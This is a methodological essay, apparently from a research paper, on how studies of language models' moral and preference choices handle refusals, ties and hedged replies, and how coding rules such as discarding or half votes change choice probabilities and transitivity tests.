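A researcher can have a second model read the replies instead of writing search rules. Haonan Huang did this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The models read a dilemma with two courses of action and stated a decision in their own words. A judge model then recorded which course the reply committed to, or "no clear commitment", with refusals kept separate. The judge's task was to transcribe the decision, not to solve the dilemma. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and they never recorded opposite choices. Huang also coded a set of hard cases himself without seeing the judges' labels.

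That is strong evidence that a model can tell which course another model chose. It is weaker evidence that a model can distinguish hedges, ties and claims of incomparability, because the label "no clear commitment" covers all three.

Percentages of agreement can also look better than they are, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

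In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged which decision was right in 100 everyday dilemmas. Two of them agreed on 65%, but chance alone would have produced about 50%, so kappa was (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30. (They were judging the dilemmas and not sorting replies, which should be easier.)

When non-choice replies are rare, as they were when Dickerson and colleagues gave models the option of flipping a coin, kappa can be high even if labelers often disagree about those replies. Agreement on them should therefore be reported separately. Suppose two people label 1,000 replies. They agree on all 950 choices, which are split evenly between A and B, but on only 25 of the 50 non-choice replies, which are harder to sort. Their overall agreement is 97.5% and kappa is about 0.95.

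For the hand check, if there are only a few hundred non-choice replies, someone can read all of them, together with a random sample of the choices. If 100 randomly drawn choices contain no errors, the error rate among choices is probably below 3%.

### Reading the first token

Some researchers avoid sorting text by reading the model's probabilities directly. A language model writes one *token* at a time, which may be a word, part of a word or a number, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Wasson and colleagues showed models two moral violations, labelled 1 and 2, and asked for only the number of the worse one. They then took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply and rescaled them to sum to one:

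choice probability of 1 = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.50, "2" a probability of 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.30, rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives choice probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. This takes one query, whereas sampling replies would take many. But rescaling discards the 0.30, which would include any refusal or declared tie. Discarding it is the first-token equivalent of dropping non-choice replies, so researchers should report the leftover probability too.

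Wasson and colleagues reported that the two labels held, on average, 0.9999 of the probability for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 0.989 for Gemini and 0.984 for Llama 4. Gemini sometimes gave some probability to words that suggest indifference, such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. They correctly conclude that leaving those words out has a negligible effect on the choice probabilities.

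These averages could still hide a few exceptions. Each model answered 252 questions (126 pairs in two orders). Llama 4's average leftover probability of 0.016 adds up to about 4 over all the questions, so up to four of them could in principle have produced only other tokens. For the three models at 0.9999, other tokens could have received at most about 4% of the probability on any single question.

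The small leftover probability is weak evidence that the models were not indifferent, because it mainly measures how well they followed the instruction to answer with only a number, which rules out "Both". A model that judged two violations equally wrong and followed the instruction would still put nearly all its probability on "1" and "2", either split between them or concentrated on its default label.

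The same applies to refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which used questions about hazardous knowledge, most refusals by a Llama model began with "I", and almost none of its other answers did, so the probability of "I" as the first token could in principle reveal a refusal. But when the question required a letter, the models committed to one in every subject, including subjects where they often refused open-ended questions. A low probability of "I" when the prompt demands a number therefore doesn't show that the model would compare the options if it could answer freely.

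The option with the highest first-token probability may also differ from the answer that the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) tested this on general-knowledge questions and found a mismatch 51.4% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat. *Look at the Text* (2024) recommends reading the written answer whenever the size of this mismatch is unknown. The problem is probably much smaller in the data from Wasson and colleagues, because a reply that consists of a single number can't contradict its first token. Their method does miss any changes that reasoning would make to the answers, because they ran every model without it. They also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which do not provide token probabilities.

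A better test would give ties and claims of incomparability their own numbers, for example "3" for "equally wrong" and "4" for "neither is worse, but they are not equal". All four answers would then follow the instruction, and the researcher could read their probabilities in the same way.

### Choices that only follow position

If a model always picks the first option, all its replies pass the first step of the sorting procedure. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the two results. The table shows the results of doing this for four models choosing between patients A and B.

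| How the model answers | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Leans toward A, but mostly follows position | 100% | 20% | 60% | 80 points |
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Averaging over the two orders rightly stops the first model's habit from counting as a preference for either patient. But it also makes that model look the same as one that picks at random, and both look like a tie. The difference between the results in the two orders distinguishes the two models, so reports should include it next to the average.

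Mazeika and colleagues would count the first model as indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support for this, since it found that position affected choices most when the two options were close in value.

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) put 18 moral and value dilemmas to nine models, with 20 replies in each order of the options. They called a dilemma *position-locked* if the model's majority answer was the same letter in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, so each option was chosen exactly 50% of the time overall.

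Some locks will occur by chance. A model that picks letters at random has a majority letter in both orders on 68% of dilemmas, and at least one order splits 10–10 on the rest. The two majority letters match in half of the 68%, so about 34% of all dilemmas would look locked. Opus was locked on 61%, which is clearly more than chance, while Claude Sonnet 5's 50% could still be chance.

The locks also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Without reasoning, Opus was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client and 39% through the direct API. With reasoning, the API figure fell to 22%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas through a client with a tight token budget, but on only 22% in a setup that allowed reasoning. If a lock always expressed indifference, switching software would have to make Opus indifferent about fewer dilemmas. Reasoning could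 plausibly turn indifference into a preference, but the drop from 61% to 39% happened without it. Won and colleagues claim only that the locked answers can't be read as neutrality, not that the answers with reasoning are the model's true values.

An empty answer can follow a particular word, such as "yes", as well as a position. Himmelreich also asked the trolley question with the meanings reversed, so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. GPT-4o mini said yes to the original wording 100 times out of 100 and to the reversed wording 91 times. Swapping "Yes or No" for "No or Yes" would not have exposed this tendency, since the model still said yes 88 times after that change.

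"Position-locked" should therefore be a separate label, applied to the pair because no single reply can show it. To test whether a locked pair is really a tie, a researcher can ask about it again with "equally strong claims" as a third answer, changing that answer's place in the list each time. An indifferent model should choose it wherever it appears, while a model that only follows position should keep choosing whatever is in its favored place.

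## Coding replies that name no winner

After sorting the replies, the researcher needs a *coding rule*, which turns each non-choice reply into data or leaves it out. Suppose a model answers the question about patients A and B 100 times. It picks A 30 times, picks B 10 times, and names no winner in the other 60 replies. Depending on the rule, the researcher could report that A leads by three to one, that A leads slightly, that the patients are tied, or that there is no verdict.

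In the table, *a* is the number of replies for A (30), *b* the number for B (10), *u* the number that name no winner (60) and *n* the total (100). The refusal share *s* is *u*/*n*, or 0.60.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Assumption about the 60 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | *a*/(*a* + *b*) | 0.75 for A | They would split three to one, like the other 40 |
| Half votes | (*a* + *u*/2)/*n* | 0.60 for A | They would split evenly |
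| Record a tie | Compare *a*/*n*, *b*/*n* and *u*/*n* | 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, so a tie | Each one is a judgment that A and B are equal |
| Record a missing comparison | No verdict if *s* is above a set limit | No verdict, if the limit is 0.50 | None, as long as the gap stays empty |
| Ask again until the model chooses | (*a* + later choices of A)/*n* | Between 0.30 and 0.90 | A later choice means the same as an immediate one |

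### Discarding and half votes

*Discarding* drops the 60 replies and computes shares from the rest. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used this rule in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models which of two pedestrians, drawn from 50 kinds, a self-driving car should sacrifice, and dropped every reply that did not contain one of the two labels. Rescaling first-token probabilities, as Wasson and colleagues did, applies the same rule to probabilities.

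Discarding refusals assumes that the remaining choices are a fair sample, which is plausible if refusals occur at random. A model trained to decline might refuse 60 of 100 times, whichever patient it was about to name, and the other 40 choices would then be a fair sample. But if the model answers when its reasoning happens to favor one patient and declines when the claims seem balanced, the 40 choices overstate the lead.

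*Half-vote coding* counts each non-choice reply as half a vote for A and half a vote for B. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with replies that their program could not read as a choice. The two rules are closely related:

half-vote share = 0.5 + (1 − *s*) × (discard share − 0.5)

In the example, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 0.25 to 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Half votes therefore move results toward 0.5, most strongly for pairs with the largest share of non-choice replies. They never change the winner, because 1 − *s* is positive whenever at least one reply makes a choice. If no reply does, half votes give 0.5, while discarding gives no result because it would mean dividing by zero.

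Half votes have a better justification for models than for people. Mazeika and colleagues found that on close pairs GPT-4o tends to pick the same letter, whichever option that letter labels. If a model would do the same whenever it was forced to answer instead of declining, its forced answers would split evenly between the two options, provided the researcher used both orders equally often. This argument does not apply to a model that declines out of habit when it has a clear favorite.

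Half votes can also make a result look more precise than it is. The standard error of the discard share is about 0.07, because only 40 replies count. The standard error of the half-vote share is about 0.03, partly because the 60 half votes all have the same value. The smaller error measures how much the coded score would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment, but it doesn't measure whether half a vote was the right value for those replies.

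### Ties and missing comparisons

To record ties, the researcher keeps three shares instead of one: replies that favor A, replies that favor B, and replies that name no winner. The largest share determines the pair's verdict, so the example is a tie even though A won three times as often as B. This rule suits replies such as "their claims are equally strong", but it wrongly counts a refusal as a judgment that the two claims are equal.

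Developers often train language models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of outputs with one marked as better, and they usually discard pairs that annotators considered equal. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) kept these pairs, labeled them as ties, and found that training on them with adapted versions of the method did not hurt performance on translation and summarization. Those ties came from comparing the quality of texts, so the result does not show what a model's refusal to rank two patients means.

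Recording a missing comparison leaves the pair without a verdict, whereas discarding removes replies but keeps the pair. The researcher has to pick a limit for *s*, and any limit is somewhat arbitrary. A rule that records a verdict only when a patient wins more than half of all *n* replies needs less justification. A would then need 51 wins, and reassigning the other replies could not reverse the result.

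A ranking with gaps is a partial order. *Selective preference aggregation* discusses the same idea for groups of people, and notes that few works on voting consider leaving a disagreement unresolved. Leaving the entry empty requires no assumption about the patients, but the researcher makes one by later filling the gap from other pairs, or by reporting an average over the remaining pairs as if it described all of them. Models may well decline more often on hard pairs, so the remaining pairs could be the easy ones.

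### Asking again

Asking again appears to avoid the problem, since every reply ends up as a choice. Samway and colleagues did this in their study of self-driving cars, with up to ten attempts per dilemma. But if the researcher repeats the same question in a new conversation, and each attempt has the same chances as before, the result is the same as discarding. A wins 0.30 of the first attempts, then 0.30 of the 0.60 that go to a second attempt, and so on:

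0.30 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.60² × 0.30 + … = 0.30/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75

This takes 2.5 queries per choice on average. The researcher learns no more about the 60 replies than if they had been discarded, and won't know they occurred unless the records include the failed attempts.

The two rules can give different results when the refusal share depends on the order of the options. Suppose the 100 replies were really these:

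| Order | A | B | No winner | A's share of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 28 | 2 | 20 | 93% |
| A listed second | 2 | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |

Asking again until all 100 replies were choices would give 50 choices in each order, and A would win about 57% of them, the average of 93% and 20%. Discarding the replies that name no winner and pooling the rest gives 75%, because three-quarters of the remaining choices come from the order that favors A. Discarding therefore brings back the position effect that asking in both orders was meant to cancel. Computing A's share separately for each order and then averaging the two avoids this.

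If the second request has different wording, such as "You must choose one", the researcher is measuring forced answers directly. The 60 replies could then all go to A, all go to B, or split in any way. If *q* is the fraction that go to A, then

A's forced share = (*a* + *q* × *u*)/*n* = 0.30 + 0.60*q*

A's share of the total is 0.30 when *q*, the fraction of refusals credited to A, is 0, and 0.90 when *q* is 1. Discarding refusals is equivalent to setting *q* to 0.75, and counting each as half a vote for either side sets it to 0.5. B would be ahead if *q* were below one third. The gap between the two bounds always equals the refusal share *s*, so the choice of rule hardly matters when *s* is 0.02 but can decide the result when *s* is 0.60.

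The bounds also rest on the assumption that the 40 replies that named a patient would have named the same one under the new wording. The trolley experiment with GPT-4o shows that this can fail. Of its 1,000 replies, 303 were yeses and 490 made no choice, so the bounds on the share of yeses were 30% and 79%. Yet the model said yes every time when the prompt described the dilemma in full, so the new wording must have changed some of the noes as well as the non-choice replies.

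### A test on people

Discarding replies that name no winner and counting them as half votes both predict what people would do if they had to choose, so a researcher can test them. McElfresh and colleagues asked 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. In all 15 questions, the same patient got more votes in both groups.

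| Group and rule | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Could flip a coin, 275 flips discarded | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Could flip a coin, 275 flips as half votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Discarding replies that named no winner overestimated the majority share by about five points, and counting them as half votes underestimated it by about six. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions (p < 0.01 for each). Their chi-squared test treats the votes as independent, but each person answered 15 questions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than p < 0.01 implies. With these counts, the result for discarding would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the votes carried less than about 45% as much information as independent votes.

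The same figures give an estimate of *q*. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the majority patient under a forced choice, since (581 + 0.71 × 275)/930 is about 83.4%. Discarding sets that figure at 89% and half votes at 50%. The estimate falls about halfway between them, as it would if some people followed their usual leanings when forced and others picked at random. (McElfresh and colleagues include this kind of mixture in their later models of indecision.)

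But this does not make 71%, or the midpoint between the two rules, a safe correction for other questions. The forced share was between the two predictions on nine of the 15 questions, below both on four and above both on two. The table shows three of the 15 questions.

| Question | Coin flips, out of 62 | Forced share | Discard | Half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 63% | 86% | 71% |
| 8 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 73% |
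| 10 | 35 | 90% | 81% | 64% |

(The published table has 2 coin flips for question 1, but the row adds up to 62 people, and the column to 275 flips, only if the number is 26.)

With about 60 people in each group, chance could explain some of this variation, but not the 26-point error from using half votes on question 10. For the two groups to match on that question, about 34 of the 35 people who flipped a coin would have had to pick the majority patient. On question 1, only about 8 of the 26 people who flipped a coin would have had to do so.

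A remark by McElfresh and colleagues suggests how a result like the one on question 10 can arise. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when they could have one. They apparently noticed the difference but did not think it should decide who gets a kidney. Half votes don't record that nearly everyone who declines for this reason would lean the same way if forced. Still, a researcher who wants to know what people think is fair might reasonably trust the coin flips over the forced answers.

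The bounds did better than either rule. The lower bound is the majority patient's share if every coin flip goes to the other patient, and the upper bound is that share if every flip goes to the majority patient. The forced share fell between the two on all 15 questions. This test is easy to pass on questions with many flips, because the bounds are then far apart. On question 10, they are 56 points apart.

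The 71% can't be assumed to hold for language models, which may decline for different reasons. But the experiment is easy to repeat on a model, with the advantage that the researcher can put both versions of the question to the same model instead of comparing two groups of people. If the model in the kidney example picked A in 80 out of 100 forced answers, *q* would be (80 − 30)/60, or about 0.83, and discarding would come closer to the forced result than half votes would. A forced answer may be arbitrary, so *q* describes what the model does when it has to answer and need not reflect a judgment about the patients.

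### What studies of language models do

Current studies use several of these rules, sometimes for reasons unrelated to what the replies mean. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the preferences that 24 models state with those they reveal in concrete scenarios. The models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time when asked for stated preferences. The paper reports these rates as a finding but then excludes the replies, because keeping them would have produced too many ties in the rankings it correlates.

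Replies that name no winner are a problem for the statistic, and dropping them does not make the remaining rankings representative. At a refusal share of 48.2%, the bounds on a choice probability are 48 points apart, and at 100% there are no choices left to build a ranking from. Dropping them also treats different kinds of reply as the same. Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, while Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends". The researchers could have recorded Gemma's answers as ties, but "Depends" is a hedge and supports neither a tie nor a winner.

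Zhou and Ackerman handled non-choice replies in three ways within one study. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and counted each unreadable reply as half a vote for each option. This pulls the result closer to 50% as the share of unreadable replies, *s*, grows. An option chosen in 90% of the readable replies gets 88% of the votes if *s* is 0.05, and 70% if *s* is 0.50.

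Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models write better when a good text would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. A panel of three other models compared each text with one written for a low-ranked outcome, and could declare a tie. Zhou and Ackerman discarded the ties, which left 3,865 of 8,400 comparisons. Texts written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of these on average, which is indistinguishable from chance. Counting each tie as half a win would have given roughly 50.5%, so their conclusion does not depend on how ties are coded. The two rules give nearly the same result when the remaining choices are split almost evenly, even if more than half the data are ties.

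The same study also attached harmful outcomes to the writing tasks. Some models refused to write, and Zhou and Ackerman removed those refusals before the analysis. The remaining texts won 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no outcome attached, which suggests that models write worse when the outcome is harmful. Refusing could be the most extreme form of that reaction, and if so, removing the refusals understates the effect. For example, if a tenth of the texts had been refusals and each had counted as a loss, the win rate would have been about 36%.

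Chawla and colleagues write that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations, or state that they are picking at random. They allow for random picks in their statistical model, in which a choice is a fair coin toss with probability α and otherwise follows the ranking:

probability of choosing A = α/2 + (1 − α) × (probability according to the ranking)

This has the same form as half-vote coding, with α in place of *s*. But a researcher can count *s* separately for every pair, whereas α is estimated for a whole ranking, using only the replies that were not discarded. α can therefore reflect random answers that look like choices, but not refusals that the program had already removed. If refusals cluster on particular pairs, the discarded replies would show this most directly. Chawla and colleagues note that the number of usable replies can vary slightly between pairs.

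Other studies discard choices as well as non-choice replies. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between two values, such as truth and loyalty. They reported invalid-reply rates of about 20% for Mistral-7B, 10% for Mixtral-8x7B and close to zero for the rest. To measure which values the models prefer, they used only the dilemmas where a model made the same choice under all four wordings of the question. They also left out models less consistent than Llama-3-8B, which made the same choice under all four wordings on 47.4% of dilemmas.

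On average, models chose truth over loyalty in 93.48% of the remaining dilemmas. Suppose one model kept 47.4% of its dilemmas and chose truth in 93% of those. Its four answers to each of the other dilemmas must have included at least one for truth and one for loyalty. Truth would then account for between 57% and 84% of all its answers, which is still a preference for truth, but a much weaker one than 93% suggests. Yuan and colleagues state that they restricted the analysis to definite preferences, so the 93% is accurate for those, but it is not a choice probability over all the dilemmas.

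Some papers give no rule for replies that name no winner. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios ten times, a total of 102,960 queries. The prompt asked for only "A" or "B", and the preference for a scenario in each pair is the number of times the model chose it, divided by ten. Autenrieth does not explain in the method section how any other reply was handled.

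A rule was needed only if some replies named no winner. In that case, dividing a scenario's wins by ten would count each of those replies as a loss for that scenario. In the kidney example, the same formula gives A a share of 0.30, which looks as if B won 70 to 30, although B won only 10 times. A program could also have dropped those replies or filled them in some other way, and a reader can't tell which.

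Autenrieth also found 1,018 pairs with a share of exactly 0.5 and treated them as indifference. With five queries in each order, a model that always answered "A" would produce that share, and so would ten refusals each coded as half a vote. Publishing *a*, *b* and *u* for each pair and each order would let readers tell these cases apart and apply whichever rule they think is right.

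## How the coding rule changes measured transitivity

A coding rule gives each pair a number, and a test of transitivity checks whether the numbers for several pairs are consistent with each other. The same replies can pass a test under one rule and fail it under another. Tests that depend on the size of each majority are the most sensitive to the choice of rule. If a test uses only which option has the majority, the result is the same whether the researcher discards non-choice replies or counts them as half votes, as long as some replies for every pair choose an option.

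### Five measures

P(AB) is the choice probability of A over B, so P(BA) = 1 − P(AB).

| Measure | What it counts or requires |
|---|---|
| Share of cyclic triples | The number of triples whose majorities form a preference cycle, divided by the number of all triples |
| Weak utility model | One order in which every item has a choice probability of at least 0.5 against every item below it |
| High certainty model | The same, with 0.9 instead of 0.5 |
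| Random utility test | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is at most 1 for any three items, whichever of them is called A, B or C |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 0.5, then P(AC) is at least as large as the larger of the two |

The share of cyclic triples is the easiest measure of intransitivity to compute. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses it for models that compare texts, and reports both the average share and the fraction of documents with at least one cycle. The two figures can differ widely. Seven items make 35 triples, so a single cycle is a share of under 3%, but it means that no ranking of the seven items fits every comparison.

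A count of this kind does not show what process could have produced the choices. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticized a descriptive "index of intransitivity" for this reason in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study of people. They reclassified the participants using two tests based on models of choice.

The weak utility and high certainty models assume that the chooser has one fixed order and sometimes makes errors in following it. The random utility test assumes that the chooser makes no errors but draws a complete order from a mix of orders each time, so the choices vary because the order does. It follows that the *triple sum*, P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC), is at most 1. Each order can be scored as 1 if A is above B, plus 1 if B is above C, minus 1 if A is above C. The score can't be 2, because A would have to be above B and B above C without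 A being above C. The score is therefore at most 1 for every order, and so is its average over the mix, which is the triple sum.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) points out that checking all the triple sums is a complete test for up to five items. Wasson and colleagues, who studied seven moral principles, listed all 5,040 possible orders and used a program to search for a mix of them that reproduced all 21 choice probabilities.

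Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. Wasson and colleagues give the example of P(AB) = 0.6, P(BC) = 0.6 and P(AC) = 0.4. The majorities form a cycle, so no single order fits them, but the triple sum is only 0.8, so a mix of orders does fit.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than the weak utility model because it also restricts the size of the majorities. Chawla and colleagues measured how far P(AC) fell short on average in their self-driving car experiment. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. The shortfalls remained when the researchers looked at one prompt wording and one order of options at a time. They conclude that no single ranking with independent random errors explains the choices,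 and that a mix of several rankings often predicts them better. (They call models with independent errors "random utility models", a narrower family than the one behind the triple sum.)

### What half votes do to each measure

If an option gets a share *p* of the answers after refusals are discarded, counting each refusal as half a vote for each option changes that share to 0.5 + (1 − *s*) × (*p* − 0.5), where *s* is the share of responses that are refusals. This shrinks majorities but never reverses them, even if *s* differs from pair to pair.

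The weak utility model and the share of cyclic triples therefore give the same verdict under both rules, provided every pair has some choices.

The high certainty model is much more sensitive. If every choice goes to A, A's half-vote share is 1 − *s*/2, which falls below 0.9 when *s* is above 0.2. A single pair with *s* above 0.2 therefore makes the whole set of items fail, however consistent the choices are.

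Half votes can also turn a failure of the random utility test into a pass. No half-vote share can be above 1 − *s*/2 or below *s*/2, so if *s* is the same for all three pairs, the triple sum is at most 2 × (1 − *s*/2) − *s*/2 = 2 − 1.5*s*. When *s* is two thirds or more, that is at most 1, and every triple passes regardless of what the model chose. (If the pairs have different refusal shares, a pass is guaranteed when the three shares add up to 2 or more.) Smaller refusal shares relax the test by smaller amounts:

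half-vote triple sum = 0.5 + (1 − *s*) × (discard triple sum − 0.5)

| *s* on every pair | Discard share needed to reach 0.9 with half votes | Largest discard triple sum that passes with half votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | Impossible | 1.50 |
| 0.67 | Impossible | 2.00, the highest possible |

When all three pairs have the same refusal share *s*, counting each refusal as half a vote for each option multiplies any shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity by 1 − *s*, but doesn't change whether the triple passes. Unequal refusal shares can change the result. For example, a triple passes if P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85 with refusals discarded. But if half of the replies about A and C are refusals and the other pairs have none, counting half votes lowers P(AC) to 0.675, and the triple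 fails because this is below 0.80.

Researchers can also keep the non-choice replies as a third outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) does this with ties, so that the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie add up to 1, and then requires strong stochastic transitivity. If more than half of the replies to every pair are ties, no item has a win probability of 0.5 or more against any other. The transitivity condition applies only to triples with win probabilities that high, so every triple passes without being tested.

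### Three patients under two rules

In the kidney example, the coding rule can decide whether a model passes the transitivity test. Suppose a model answers each question 100 times, naming no winner in 70 replies. In the other 30, it always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so its choices form a perfect cycle. If the replies without a winner are discarded, P(AB) and P(BC) are 1 and P(AC) is 0, so the triple sum is 2, the worst possible result. If each of those replies instead counts as half a vote for each patient, the three probabilities are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35, and the triple sum is 0.95, which passes.

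The pass is arithmetically correct. A chooser who used the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often would pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, a slightly stronger cycle than in the half-vote data. But the 0.65 looks like the result of mixed orders only because it includes 70 replies per question in which the model did not rank anyone. The weak utility model fails under both rules, so testing it would have revealed the cycle.

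Suppose the model always picks A over B and B over C, but always declines to compare A with C because a two-year age difference seems too small. Discarding the refusals leaves no choice probability for A and C, so the triple drops out and no violation is recorded. Counting each refusal as half a vote for each option gives probabilities of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. These pass the weak utility model, because the order ABC has a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair, but they fail the triple-sum test with a sum of 1.5.

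Whether this second model passes also depends on how the researcher words the 0.5 test. Song and colleagues require that, for every arrangement of three items, P(AC) is at least 0.5 whenever P(AB) and P(BC) both are. If the items are taken in the order B, C, A, then B beats C and C is level with A, so B should be at least level with A, but B never beats A. The model fails this version and passes the version that requires a single order. Wasson and colleagues define the weak utility model by a single order but describe a check of every arrangement. Their probabilities come from first tokens and should almost never equal 0.5 exactly, so the difference hardly matters for them. Half votes produce an exact 0.5 whenever a pair has no choices or an even split, so a researcher who uses them has to state which version the test follows.

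*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses the rule that if A beats B, and B beats or ties with C, then A must beat C. The second model breaks this rule if its refusals are really ties. If they only express reluctance to choose, the model may well rank A above C, and its judgments would then be consistent.

Half votes can also make a consistent model fail. Suppose a model picks no winner in half of its replies about A and C, but otherwise always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Discarding the replies without a winner gives a triple sum of 1, which passes. Counting each as half a vote lowers P(AC) to 0.75 and raises the sum to 1.25, which fails.

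| What the model does | Discard | Half votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses in a cycle, 70% non-choice replies on each pair | Triple sum 2, fail | Triple sum 0.95, pass |
| A over B, B over C, never chooses between A and C | Triple drops out | Triple sum 1.5, fail |
| Always follows the order ABC, 50% non-choice replies on A and C only | Triple sum 1, pass | Triple sum 1.25, fail |

For a model like the one in the last row, the half-vote triple sum is 1 plus half the difference between the refusal share for the pair A and C and the combined refusal shares for the other two pairs. This kind of failure can occur whenever refusals concentrate on one pair.

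### How many triples are left

A triple can be tested for transitivity only if all three of its pairs have verdicts. If 20% of the pairs have no verdict, and the gaps are random, about 51% of the triples remain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With 10% of the pairs missing, 73% remain, and with half missing, 12.5%. If a set passes only when all its complete triples are transitive, losing triples can turn a failure into a pass but never a pass into a failure.

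Gaps that cluster on one item remove fewer triples than the same number of random gaps. Suppose a model refuses every question that involves one of seven items. That removes six of the 21 pairs and 15 of the 35 triples, whereas six random gaps would remove about 23 triples. None of the remaining triples includes the refused item, so the result cannot show where it belongs in the ordering.

Counting cyclic triples can also miss a cycle when data are incomplete. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but has no verdict for A and C or for B and D. No order fits these four verdicts, but the count finds no cycles because every triple contains one of the two missing pairs. This cannot happen with complete data, where any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. When pairs are missing, researchers should therefore check whether any order fits all the remaining verdicts instead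 of only counting triples.

### Refusals do not fall at random

The 51% figure assumes that gaps occur at random, and most of the evidence is against that. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 4.30% of trials were flagged as refusals, and the great majority of those concerned two veterinary dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused these two in every trial of one rewritten version of the question, whichever way round it was asked. The coding rule therefore determines the result for those dilemmas, even though the average refusal rate is low. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the exception. In 118 of its 121 flagged replies, it discussed the question but would not put a moral judgment on a numerical scale, so the automatic flag had combined two kinds of reply that a researcher may want to code differently.

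Refusals also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) assigned personas to three older models before asking them trolley-style questions. Llama 2 gave a valid answer 93.2% of the time without a persona, 17.1% of the time as a woman and 11.4% as a man, while GPT-4o stayed above 92% throughout. Counting invalid answers as half votes would keep Llama 2's choice probabilities as a man between 0.44 and 0.56 on average, which could be mistaken for moral indifference. It would also make nearly all of its triples pass the random utility inequality. Samway and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the prompt could have a fairly large effect on how many dilemmas a model answered.

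*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether missing responses are random. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave no response in most of the conditions about fracking, and Claude 3 Haiku often gave none in a different group of conditions. In another experiment, the missing responses had no clear cause, which is consistent with random gaps. A researcher can test for randomness, rather than assume it or rule it out, by comparing *s* across pairs, items and presentation orders.

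It is harder to know what the model would have chosen if it had not refused. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* partly answers this for the footbridge dilemma, because changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" greatly reduced two models' refusals.

| Model and wording | Yes | No | Refusals | Share of no, discard | Share of no, half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, "Yes or No" | 5 | 40 | 55 | 89% | 68% |
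| o3, "No or Yes" | 6 | 66 | 28 | 92% | 80% |
| o3-mini, "Yes or No" | 2 | 12 | 86 | 86% | 55% |
| o3-mini, "No or Yes" | 2 | 46 | 52 | 96% | 72% |

Nearly all of the refusals that disappeared became noes. If the new wording changed nothing else, o3 had leaned clearly towards no when it refused, and discarding the refusals came closer to that lean than counting them as half votes. But a full description of the dilemma led o3 to say yes 43 times and refuse 30 times, so the majority changed from no to yes. Discarding refusals and counting them as half votes always give the same majority, but it can be the wrong one. Himmelreich concludes that researchers must analyze non-engagement rather than exclude it.

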